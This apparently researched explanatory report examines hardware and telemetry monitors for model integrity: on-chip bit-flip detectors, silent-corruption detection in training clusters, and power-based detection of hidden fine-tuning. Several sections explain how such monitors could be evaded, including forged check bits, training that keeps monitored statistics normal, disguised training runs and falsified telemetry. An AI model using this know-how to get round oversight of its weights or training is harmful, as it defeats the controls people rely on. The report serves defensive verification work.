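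The notice also recommends data-centre products where security matters more. All four cards in the GPUThor tests use GDDR6 memory, whereas data-centre accelerators such as the H100 use HBM. This difference doesn't prove that HBM is safe, because laboratory tests had already produced bit flips in HBM2, an older generation. In 2025, Lin and colleagues noted that nobody had studied the newer HBM2e and HBM3. Not all data-centre products use HBM, either. NVIDIA's A10 uses GDDR6, though OSG points out that NVIDIA has not confirmed it as vulnerable.

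### A detector that measures activations

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest existing design to an AI monitor inside a chip. The four-part system builds on the observation that each layer of an unaltered model produces activations with fairly stable statistics, which change when the weights are altered.

As the model runs, counters beside the arithmetic units record statistics about each layer's activations, including the mean, the variance, the share of values near zero (sparsity), how evenly the values are spread (entropy) and how extreme the largest ones are (kurtosis). The chip compares these statistics with stored values from earlier runs of the clean model, so it doesn't need a second copy of the model.

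A small detector, trained on runs of the clean model and of deliberately damaged copies, then classifies each run as clean or altered. To allow for ordinary variation, the system also sets an alarm threshold two standard deviations above the mean of the clean readings. If the readings followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of clean ones would exceed this threshold by chance.

If the detector raises an alarm, the system looks for the damaged layer. It computes a deviation score for each layer, which is the average relative change in that layer's statistics:

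score = average of |current value − clean value| / clean value

The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The example below uses four statistics and invented numbers.

| Statistic | Clean value | Current value | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Sparsity | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Entropy | 3.00 | 3.03 | 0.01 |
| Kurtosis | 5.00 | 7.10 | 0.42 |

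The score is (0.12 + 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.42) / 4 = 0.20. Suppose this layer scored 0.03 in clean runs, which gives a shift of 0.17. If the shifts have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the threshold is 0.01 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.05, so the system flags the layer.

Finally, the system tries to repair the flagged layer by finding weights unusually far from the layer's clean mean and resetting them to that mean. This removes the extreme values that exponent flips create, but it cannot recover the original weights, because the chip stores only each layer's mean and standard deviation.

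### How well BARE-AI detects flips

Rahaman and colleagues report detection accuracy of up to 98% on image models and between 74% and 95% on language models. The language models were small by current standards, the largest having about a billion weights. Results also varied with the type of bit that flipped:

| Flipped bit | Detection accuracy | False positives | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
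| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Mantissa | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

Mantissa flips are hard to detect because they barely change the model, so missing them usually does little harm. The false-positive column gives different rates for different types of flip, but a clean run contains no flip, so a detector in real use can have only one false-positive rate. The different rates suggest that each type of flip was tested separately, and a detector sensitive enough to catch mantissa flips may flag 10–15% of clean runs.

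In other tests the false-positive rate was 4.2% with single random flips, 2.9% with eight flips, and between 3.6% and 3.9% with 100 to 1,000 flips. The detector gives a verdict on every input, so if 4% of clean inputs set it off, a server that handles 1,000 requests an hour would raise 40 false alarms an hour.

Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce this number, unless the same unusual kind of request kept causing them. After such a run, the operator could hash the weights again to find out whether they had changed.

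Repair worked well for some image models. ResNet-50, for example, fell from 75.3% to 5.2% accuracy after 20 flips and recovered to 72.5%. Repair largely failed for language models. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 67.3% to 22% and recovered only to 27%. Some of the repair results also conflict. In one table, ResNet-18 recovered from 29.3% to 46.9% after an attack on its sign bits. In another, it recovered from the same 29.3% to 94.1%, which is higher than the undamaged model's 93.1%.

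No one has built the chip. Rahaman and colleagues measured detection on an ordinary GPU, using software to imitate the counters. Their detector combined three machine-learning methods, including one that models sequences. The version intended for the chip is a much smaller network, with layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons, and may be less accurate.

The detector's reported accuracy may also not carry over to a chip serving real users. The most informative measurements included the model's loss, which is its error compared with the correct answers, and such a chip does not have those answers. The planned on-chip version relies instead on measurements it could make, such as sparsity and entropy.

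The overhead figures come from circuit synthesis, in which design software converts a circuit description into logic gates and estimates their size and power. The monitor added 3.4–3.9% to the chip's area and less than 3% to its energy use, and made the model about 10% slower. With only 20 counters, the slowdown was 6.3% and detection accuracy was 93.6%.

These percentages compare the monitor with scaled-up estimates of Eyeriss, a small research accelerator for image recognition. A 10% slowdown might be tolerable in a phone or a car, but a data centre would need about 10% more chips to do the same work.

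### Why a small monitor is easier to protect

An attacker who can flip bits in the weights might also try to flip bits in the monitor. Rahaman and colleagues address this well by keeping the monitor in a different type of memory. The weights are so large that they have to sit in dense memory outside the processor, where Rowhammer works. The monitor needs only a few kilobytes, so it fits in memory on the chip itself, which Rowhammer does not affect and users' programs have no address for.

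A small monitor also takes little memory or chip area to reinforce. Adding 12.5% extra check bits to the monitor's few kilobytes takes a few hundred bytes, whereas the same protection for a one-terabyte model would take 125 gigabytes. The designers could build three copies of the detector and use the majority result, which would add less than 4% to the area of the smallest accelerator they considered.

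BARE-AI's overhead depends on the number of layers and counters and stays the same however many bits an attacker flips, whereas ECC needs more check bits for each additional flip it has to repair.

But protecting the monitor's memory only helps if the attacker has no other way to disable it. The chip's firmware sets the thresholds and switches the counters on, so anyone who takes over the firmware can turn the monitor off. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also exclude flaws planted during manufacture and attackers who probe the chip physically.

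The reference values are another weak point because, like reference hashes, they need replacing after every authorised update. An insider who can install new values can record them from a tampered model, and the monitor will treat that model as normal. A developer would therefore have to sign the reference values together with the weights.

### Hiding check bits in the weights

SANAI, from a team that includes two of the BARE-AI researchers, checks the weights directly. Because the lowest bit of an 8-bit weight has little effect on the model, SANAI stores check bits there without using additional memory.

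The hardware version divides the weights into blocks of 16, or 128 bits. The code protects the top seven bits of each weight, 112 bits in all, using 14 check bits that replace the lowest bits of 14 of the weights. Any one to four flips among these 126 bits will make the data and the check bits disagree. A small circuit tests each block for this on its way from memory to the arithmetic units. The lowest bits of the other two weights are outside the code, but a flip in either changes that weight by only one step.

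Rahaman and colleagues injected 70,192 single flips, and the circuit detected all of them. It raised no false alarms while the undamaged network classified 100 images. When they loaded weights without the check bits, it raised an alarm on all 100. In a separate test with 1,000 images, adding the check bits had no measurable effect on accuracy.

The circuit took up 0.41% of the accelerator's area and increased its power use by 0.63%, without delaying the computation. Like the figures for BARE-AI, these come from synthesis. The accelerator was tiny, and its network had only 140,384 weights.

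This circuit raises an alarm but does not repair anything, because automatic repair would mishandle triple flips, as ECC does. When the designers tried a version that repaired up to two flips per block, it miscorrected about 47% of blocks with three flips, leaving them with wrong values. They left repair to software, which uses a stronger code for the most important layers.

The software restored Llama-3-8B-Instruct to its original score of 70% after the SilentStriker attack. It also raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 10.1% to 94.9% on CIFAR-10, a ten-category image test, after 500 chosen bit flips. On ImageNet, the same attack left ResNet-18 at 1.5% even after repair. The code covered only 10% of that model, and flips in the other 90% were enough to ruin it.

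An exact check like this is better than a statistical detector for finding altered weights because it gives a definite answer, rarely if ever raises a false alarm and adds less overhead. But it covers the weights only until they reach the arithmetic units. If a faulty circuit then multiplies them incorrectly, the check bits will still match, while BARE-AI might detect the abnormal activations. BARE-AI also works on weights that nobody has prepared in advance, and a chip could use both methods.

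An attacker who knows SANAI's design can alter the weights and forge matching check bits without the secret key that the circuit uses to scramble them, although Rahaman and colleagues argue that this is impossible. The code is linear, so a given change to the weights always requires flipping the same check bits, whatever the key. The attacker can work out those flips and make them along with the change.

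This would be very hard with Rowhammer, since the attacker would need at least five precise bit flips in one block. A malicious program with permission to write to memory could do it easily, and the paper's threat model explicitly includes such programs. A message authentication code, like those SeDA computes for each block, avoids this weakness because an attacker without the key can't predict how its output will change.

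### Would a bit-flip detector notice fine-tuning?

A bit-flip attack, unlike careful fine-tuning, makes a few large changes to the weights. Neither *BARE-AI* nor *SANAI* tests whether its monitor would detect a bit-flip attack.

There is some reason to expect BARE-AI to generalise. When it was trained on flips chosen by the gradient search and tested on random flips, its accuracy fell only from 95.5% to 93.8%. It also measures what the model computes, so in principle the cause of a change shouldn't matter.

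The evidence against a chip noticing such changes is stronger. Small changes spread over many weights resemble mantissa flips, on which BARE-AI did worst. A backdoor may also leave activations within their normal range until its trigger appears. An attacker who fine-tunes a model can add a training penalty that keeps the monitored statistics close to their clean values. BARE-AI still detected at least 93.8% of attacks that tried to hide from it in this way, but those attackers could flip only a handful of bits, whereas fine-tuning lets an attacker adjust billions of weights.

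Harmless changes could also cause false alarms, because activations would shift after an authorised update or if users began asking about different subjects. Rahaman and colleagues leave such shifts in normal use to future work. A fair test would need at least three altered copies of the same model: one with harmless fine-tuning, one with a backdoor, and one with a backdoor trained to avoid detection. The researchers would have to set the alarm threshold before the test, using varied and realistic requests.

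*SANAI* includes a fine-tuning experiment that tests whether an owner can adapt a protected model without adding the check bits again. After ten rounds of fine-tuning at the two gentler settings, every check bit was still readable. At the most aggressive setting, 0.003–0.004% were lost. The experiment did not measure whether the checker would flag the new weights. It also used the software code, which protected only the top three bits of about a fifth of the weights and so would not cover most small changes.

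SANAI's hardware checker would probably do much better, because it covers nearly every bit. If someone altered a block without regard to the check bits, the 14 bits would still match by chance about once in 16,384 times. But fine-tuning usually alters many blocks, so at least one would probably fail the check. An attacker who knew the design could still correct the check bits, as described above. To detect fine-tuning, an operator would do better to rehash the loaded weights, provided the attacker does not control the software that computes the hash.

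## How do operators catch faulty hardware that silently changes a model's results?

The on-chip detectors in the previous section are research designs, but large data centres already run automatic monitors for silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware returns a wrong result without raising an error. This can change what a model computes even when the weights in memory are exactly the approved ones. The monitors are meant to catch accidental faults, and operators have published results from tens of millions of hours of real training.

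### How a chip gets a sum wrong

An arithmetic circuit can wear out without failing completely. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 faulty GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The GPU manufacturer's analysis suggests that repeated intensive computation stresses the circuits and gradually changes their electrical resistance, until some calculations come out wrong.

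Error-correcting memory doesn't catch a processor's calculation errors, because it stores the wrong result with valid check bits, and the software then uses that result. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a processor that sometimes calculated the size of a file as 0 when the file was not empty. The software skipped those files, and a database lost data.

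The faults can be confined to particular circuits or appear only intermittently. In another ByteDance study, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced one fault to the matrix circuits of a single unit on a GPU. The unit's other circuits handled the same inputs correctly. A second GPU should have returned −8.58 × 10²⁰ but occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When the researchers trained a small language model on this second GPU 50 times with identical settings, only one run differed from the others.

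Faulty circuits also tend to corrupt several bits at once. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the individual logic gates of a GPU and found that only a minority of the resulting bit-flip patterns involved a single bit. Detectors tested only on single-bit flips may therefore perform differently on worn hardware.

Few chips silently corrupt results, but large training runs use so many chips that operators encounter these faults regularly. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices. Google expected silent corruption to affect the training of its Gemini models every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). Meta had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,000 GPUs. Six of them, or one every nine days, are listed as silent corruption in Lockwood's copy of the company's breakdown. Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents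 in 35 million GPU-hours, equivalent to about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. These figures are similar, but they exclude any corruption that nobody noticed.

### How one wrong value spreads

In a large training run, many groups of accelerators each process a different share of the data and calculate gradients, which indicate how the weights should change. The groups then average their gradients and all apply the same update. One accelerator's mistake can reach every copy of the model in one step, and all later steps build on it.

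Some errors are obvious. A corrupted number can become NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for undefined results such as 0/0. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so it soon spreads through the whole cluster and training stops. A wrong gradient within the normal range is harder to trace, because the cluster uses it like any other gradient. Meta warns that training may then appear to progress for weeks or months without improving the model.

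Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, measured how silent errors affect training on 15 real servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained the same model on each faulty server and on a healthy one, using software that made healthy servers produce bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference had to come from the fault. The largest error in a gradient was 5.1% of the gradient's size. The training loss looked the same on the faulty and healthy servers, but the faulty servers' weights drifted steadily away from the healthy one's. One server made no errors for about 450 steps before its weights began to drift.

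This drift often did no harm. When the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on multiple-choice questions, most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's, and their answers differed no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one server, the loss jumped near the end of a run, and the model scored zero on a test where the healthy server's model scored 91%. The timing mattered, because models on other servers recovered from similar jumps earlier in training. *TrainSDC* (2026) similarly finds that the largest immediate error isn't always the most harmful, since some errors fade while others bias later updates.

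When a trained model answers a question, one wrong value can change a token, and every later token depends on that one. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tested this on a medical model by flipping one high-order bit in the running total of a multiplication. The generated text changed for 85% of the questions that the model answered correctly without the fault, though different text isn't always a wrong answer.

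### Test programs and logs

The simplest check is to run calculations with known answers on each chip. Meta's Fleetscanner does this while machines are out of service for maintenance, and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. If a fault appeared at a random time, the next test would be three to four weeks away on average. Meta's Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside live work, so it can cover the fleet in days.

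Testing has to continue throughout a chip's life. Of the faults that Zheng and colleagues recorded, 25% appeared in tests before deployment, 25% in the first two months of use, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year.

A chip can pass every test and still fail in real work, because many faults appear only with particular operations and ranges of numbers. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostics for hours on eight GPUs with known faults and caught only two. An earlier study had reported a detection rate of about 70%, but these eight GPUs had already passed strict screening, which had removed the GPUs with easily detected faults. Another GPU passed every test after a reboot and failed again a month later.

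Meta's third monitor, Hardware Sentinel, analyses application errors for patterns that point to one processor core, and runs no tests. Meta reports that it outperforms testing-based methods by 41%. It depends on corruption causing visible errors, and it did much worse when Zheng and colleagues applied it to GPUs.

Zheng and colleagues also found that error registers, performance counters, clock speeds and temperatures looked the same on faulty and healthy GPUs, and that memory error counts were unrelated to the faults. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a service that collects such readings from data-centre GPUs, would therefore probably miss many of these faults unless its health checks happened to trigger them.

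Engineers tend to suspect a software bug first. In one case at ByteDance, they restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in at least six of the runs, but at different steps, which finally led them to suspect the hardware.

### Computing everything twice

A more reliable check is to run the same calculation on two machines and compare the results. ByteDance's SDCHunter does this after a suspicious event, such as a jump in the loss. It splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data and checkpoint, and compares hashes of the numbers that pass between stages of the model. A mismatch shows which group of machines to remove, and training resumes on the others within an hour. SDCHunter then replays the faulty step on the suspect group and a healthy group, and compares them layer by layer to find the GPU that produced the first wrong result.

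The first stage slows the computation by less than 4%. Hashing the result of every operation would add 684%.

The table shows the share of confirmed faulty GPUs that each method found in ByteDance's records.

| Method | Faulty GPUs found |
|---|---|
| Hardware Sentinel's analysis of errors | 17.5% |
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% |
| Watching the loss and gradients | 25% |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
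| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose faults | 37.5% |
| Checking that training statistics stay within calculated limits | 50% |
| SDCHunter | 100% |

The last figure covers only GPUs that ByteDance had already confirmed as faulty, so it leaves out any fault that every method missed. SDCHunter found 91% of artificial faults. It also starts only after someone notices a problem, and 15 of the 18 incidents in the study by Lei and colleagues caused no visible failure.

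Other designs compare results during normal training. Ma and colleagues suggest adding one spare copy of the model, which repeats the work of a different regular copy at each step. In a run with 100 copies, this would need about 1% more hardware and could check each copy once every 100 steps. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that recomputes a step only when its update looks harmful. This limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

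Close monitoring can make a fault show up less often. When Zheng and colleagues monitored two faulty GPUs in great detail, the GPUs' error rates fell, probably because the extra work changed the timing of the computation. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found that one server made errors at every step under light monitoring but only rarely under heavy monitoring.

### Checking a multiplication with sums

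Checksums can test a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose a chip multiplies two matrices, or grids of numbers. The first, A, has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second, B, has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), where the 43 is 3 × 5 + 4 × 7. Suppose a faulty circuit flips one bit of the 43 and returns 47.

To find what each row of the product should add up to, the checker first adds up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15. It then multiplies A by these totals:

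1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41

3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

For the columns, it adds up the columns of A, which gives 4 and 6, and multiplies these by B to get 62 and 72. It compares all four numbers with the totals of the product that the chip returned:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual total | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | **47** | 50 | **97** | 93 |
| Actual total | **66** | 72 | | |
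| Expected total | 62 | 72 | | |

The totals for row 2 and column 1 are both 4 too high, so the error is in the entry where they cross. Subtracting 4 from that entry restores the correct value, 43. In general, the row check uses the fact that (AB)1 = A(B1), where 1 is a column of ones. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications, while computing the expected row totals takes only 17 million.

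Rounding can hide the errors that checksums are meant to catch. Training commonly uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores numbers between 256 and 512 in steps of 2. If a healthy chip adds up 4,096 such numbers, the total can easily be off by a few dozen, which would hide an error of 4 from a faulty chip. Ma and colleagues found that checksums could not reliably detect the errors on their faulty servers.

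Lei and colleagues' system, AEGIS, avoids this problem. Modern chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the products in 32 bits before rounding the result. AEGIS calculates its checksums from the 32-bit numbers, which let it detect errors roughly 10,000 times smaller in tests with artificial faults. This requires changing the program that performs the multiplication, but *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that most training relies on manufacturers' closed software, which outsiders can't modify.

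AEGIS also checks calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, training software often discards activations and computes them again later, so AEGIS can compare short fingerprints of the two results. This comparison accounted for 12 of its 18 detections. It works because most of these faults are intermittent, but it would miss a chip that made exactly the same mistake both times.

If a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats that part of the calculation while the GPU is idle and reports an error only if the results differ. The 18 incidents came from 13 faulty GPUs, and the monitoring slowed training by 0.86%. To keep the slowdown that small, AEGIS checked only a sample of the multiplications. It missed at least one more faulty GPU because the errors occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover.

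AEGIS raised few false alarms for the amount of computation it monitored. Besides its confirmed reports, it issued 21 warnings, each triggered when one machine's checksum errors were far larger than those of its peers. Eleven came from GPUs that proved faulty, and six came from a single GPU whose suspected fault no offline test could reproduce. Three others came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common.

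### A month of degraded answers

Software bugs can look like faulty hardware to users, and most of the checks above would miss them. The three bugs that affected Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025 show how long such a problem can last, even at a company that regularly tests its models. Anthropic gives these details:

| Fault | Began | Models | Requests affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
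| Routing to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
| Wrong configuration of TPU servers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | No figure | By 2 September |
| Compiler error on TPUs | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | No figure | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing bug grew worse on 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

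The events behind the compiler error began in December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and engineers added a workaround. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable. The following August, engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in which a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results.

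The same code gave correct results on ordinary CPUs. A second, healthy TPU would probably have produced the same error, so comparing two TPUs would not have caught it. Checksums would also have passed, because the error came after the matrix multiplications.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the first reports from the usual complaints and did not investigate until late in the month. It deployed a fix for the routing bug 30 days after the bug first appeared. Its usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups. These missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its scores did not reflect what users experienced. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

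Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's routine change.

Anthropic has since switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens and added tests for unexpected characters. It also plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

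### Why attackers are harder to catch than worn chips

SDCHunter's comparison assumes that at least one half of the cluster is healthy. Zheng and colleagues consider this reasonable because faulty GPUs are rare and fail independently. But an attacker who replaces a model's file changes every copy in the same way, so the altered model's results will match across all the machines.

Checksums have the same limitation, since a chip can multiply altered weights correctly. An attacker who can alter the results directly can also choose errors that cancel out. In the example above, a product with rows (15, 26) and (47, 46) has all the expected row and column totals, although every entry is wrong. A random fault would almost never do this. Multiplying by secret random numbers instead of by 1s would make it very hard to choose errors that cancel out, but substituted weights would still pass.

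Monitors get many chances to catch a worn chip. Every incident that AEGIS confirmed came from a permanent fault, which recurred seconds to days later, so checking a sample of the work was often enough to find it. But an attacker may need to interfere only once, and can avoid scheduled tests if they know the schedule.

The same methods could still catch an attacker who alters only one machine, for example by flipping bits in its memory, because that machine's results would no longer match the others'. But the monitors run in the operator's own software, so a dishonest operator or an insider with enough access could switch them off.

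## Can power and usage readings reveal hidden training?

A monitor could also detect unauthorised fine-tuning while it is happening, because training uses a chip differently from answering questions. It could look for this difference in telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself, such as its power use and temperature. This requires no access to the model's weights, so a company could accept such a monitor without exposing its model.

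### The physical trace of training

A model answering a question (inference) needs only forward passes, in which data moves through the layers from first to last. Training adds a backward pass, which goes through the layers in reverse to calculate how each weight should change, and then an update to the weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts the backward pass at about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, so processing the same text takes about three times as much arithmetic in training as in inference.

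Training on a given amount of text takes roughly three times as much energy as inference on it, and some researchers regard this extra work as a physical limit on anyone trying to hide training. But a monitor doesn't usually know how much text a chip has processed, so energy use alone can't reliably distinguish training from inference on three times as much text. The amount of arithmetic per byte of memory traffic isn't enough either. Of 286 non-training setups that Rahman and Tajdari tried on an H100, 101 fell within the range typical of training.

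The timing of power changes is more distinctive. On a single GPU, power dips briefly during the weight update, which mostly moves numbers in and out of memory. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this is the step that most distinguishes training. In a large run, many GPUs calculate at the same time and then exchange gradients, which takes less power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle that repeats about once a second, with power falling by about 30% during the exchange.

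### Nine readings, once a second

NVIDIA's GPUs already report nine useful readings: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data sent and received over the link to the host. Collecting them does not measurably slow the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari recorded them once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200.

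| Type of work | Runs | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 867 | Image classifiers and language models with up to 70 billion weights; 421 of the runs were disguised |
| Inference | 352 | Language models, image recognition, speech transcription |
| Other | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, idle GPUs |

They divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power, how much it varied and whether it rose and fell at regular intervals. A random forest then classified each window by combining the votes of 400 decision trees, each of which sorts windows by a series of yes-or-no questions about their statistics.

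In the version meant for real use, one random forest classifies whether the work is AI, and another classifies whether AI work is training. The second doesn't use absolute levels of power and memory use, because it might then just learn how much power a particular GPU or model tends to use.

The classifier was 98.2% accurate on runs excluded from its own training data. It detected 98.9% of the training in those runs (recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training (false-positive rate). Shortening the windows to five seconds reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

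These results are excellent for readings that require almost no resources to collect. But the tests used at most eight GPUs in one server, and Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they left out several common kinds of work, including inference for many users at once. Such inference is one of the main jobs of an AI data centre, so the false-positive rate in real use could be quite different.

### Unfamiliar disguises and unfamiliar chips

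Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 ways to disguise training over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. To test how well it would detect a new disguise, they trained it on all but one and tested it on the one left out. The table shows the share of disguised training it detected in the first four rounds.

| Round | Classifier that had seen no disguises | Classifier that had seen other disguises |
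|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |

Detection averaged 95.2% for unfamiliar disguises in these rounds, but fell to 43% in the hardest case, a small fine-tuning run disguised with knowledge of the classifier.

Small training runs on few GPUs matter more for detecting tampering than one would expect from the monitor's average results. Rahman and Tajdari designed the monitor to enforce limits on very large training runs, which need many GPUs and are hard to disguise. Someone who wants to plant a backdoor in an existing model may need only a small run on a few GPUs.

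The classifier did very well on unfamiliar hardware. When trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, it was 100% accurate on every GPU except the B200, for which the paper reports 99.4% in one place and 99.8% in another. However, many of the same workloads ran on several GPUs, so the training data often included the test workloads, run on other chips. The classifier also needed training data from a variety of GPUs. When trained on a single consumer GPU, it was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre GPUs.

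### When the evader knows how the monitor works

Rahman and Tajdari call an evader who knows the classifier a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing it from the regulator. Under an international agreement, however, evaders would normally know how the monitor works without stealing anything, because states that distrust each other would each want to inspect it before relying on it. The most relevant results for planning would then be those against informed evaders, which averaged 43% for small fine-tuning runs and 87% for full ones.

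One proposed defence against disguised training is to publish the detection method but keep the measurement schedule secret and change it regularly. The verifier would also combine the GPU's readings with those from other sensors, such as power meters and network taps, so that a disguise would have to work against all of them.

Taking readings on a secret schedule helps if the disguise depends on knowing when they will be taken, but it does little if the run always looks like inference. There is better evidence for combining sensors. Rahman and Tajdari connected a smart plug to a desktop computer and compared its readings with the GPU's. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68–80 watts more than the GPU reported. In some disguised runs the gap was 180–230 watts, which could not be detected from the GPU's readings alone.

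Disguising training also tends to slow it down. This could make a months-long run uneconomic, but it does little to deter small fine-tuning runs, because an attacker who needs a few hours of training can probably wait a day.

### Why most alarms would be false

Hidden training would probably be rare, so even a low false-positive rate could produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a verifier checks one 30-second window on each of 100,000 GPUs, and 100 of them are secretly training:

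true alarms = 100 × 0.989 ≈ 99

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 3,057

Only about 3% of the alarms would be real. A day contains 2,880 such windows, so at the same error rate, each harmless GPU would set off about 88 alarms a day.

The verifier could instead wait for three flagged windows in a row before raising an alarm. If errors were independent, a harmless GPU would set off this alarm with a probability of 0.0306³, or about 1 in 35,000. False alarms would fall from 3,057 to 3, while the verifier would still catch 97 of the 100 GPUs.

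But errors on one machine are correlated, because a GPU usually continues with the same job. If a harmless job looks like training in one window, it will probably look like training in the next. Suppose 1% of the harmless GPUs are running jobs that always look like training, and the remaining errors are random. Waiting for three windows would remove nearly all the random errors, but that 1% would still be flagged.

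| Rule | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One flagged window | 99 | 3,057 |
| Three in a row, all errors independent | 97 | 3 |
| Three in a row, 1% of harmless GPUs always flagged | 97 | 1,000 |
| Three in a row, same errors every time | 99 | 3,057 |

Errors can also affect many machines at once, since a harmless job spread across 100 GPUs may trigger an alarm on all of them.

Persistent errors can also hide training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated day-long power readings for a data centre and looked for training in each five-minute window. With the most effective disguise, they detected training in only about 27% of windows, and 13% of the runs escaped detection for the whole day. If the 288 windows in a day were independent, a 27% detection rate would be more than enough to catch every run. But a rhythm that was hard to detect in one window stayed hard to detect in later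 ones, so watching for longer would not have helped for most of the runs that escaped.

The detection rule adds up evidence from successive windows and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. It raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large hidden run. But real data centres run harmless jobs with a regular rhythm, such as large batches of inference, and even a GPU's power management can produce a regular rhythm. These rhythms could trigger the alarm day after day.

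A different kind of check is therefore more useful than many repetitions of the same one. Suppose investigators follow up each alarm by examining job records and re-running some of the declared work, and this clears 99% of the harmless GPUs and confirms 95% of those that are training. Of the 97 true and 1,000 false alarms in the third row of the table, about 92 true and 10 false alarms would remain, though investigators would have to follow up all 1,097 to get this result. These follow-up rates are invented, and the calculation works only if the jobs that set off false alarms don't also mislead the investigators.

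### Detailed profiling and forged readings

More detailed readings can take far longer to collect. WAVE, a 2026 system by Xu and colleagues, uses 24 counters from a profiling tool normally used to find out why code is slow. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it identifies families of inference models with 87–93% accuracy but makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long. That accuracy isn't comparable with Rahman and Tajdari's own results because the task is different. An inspector might use WAVE for spot checks, but it is too slow for continuous monitoring.

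Both methods assume that the readings are genuine. This assumption is reasonable when a cloud company monitors its customers, who don't control the host. But the owner of the GPUs could falsify the readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier can solve this problem. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on new hardware with a tamper-resistant path for the readings.

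Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume instead that neither the host nor the GPU can be trusted. Their verifier ignores the reported readings, sends the GPU puzzles and measures how long it takes to solve them. A GPU busy with other work answers more slowly. Different puzzles test different parts of the chip, including the circuits that multiply matrices.

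Their most practical test checks the GPU's memory. The procedure works as follows:

1. The verifier fills a large part of the memory with random data, 60 gigabytes in the tests on an H100.
2. At an unpredictable time, it sends a fresh random number and asks for a hash that depends on both that number and the stored data.
3. It checks the hash and the time the GPU took to return it.

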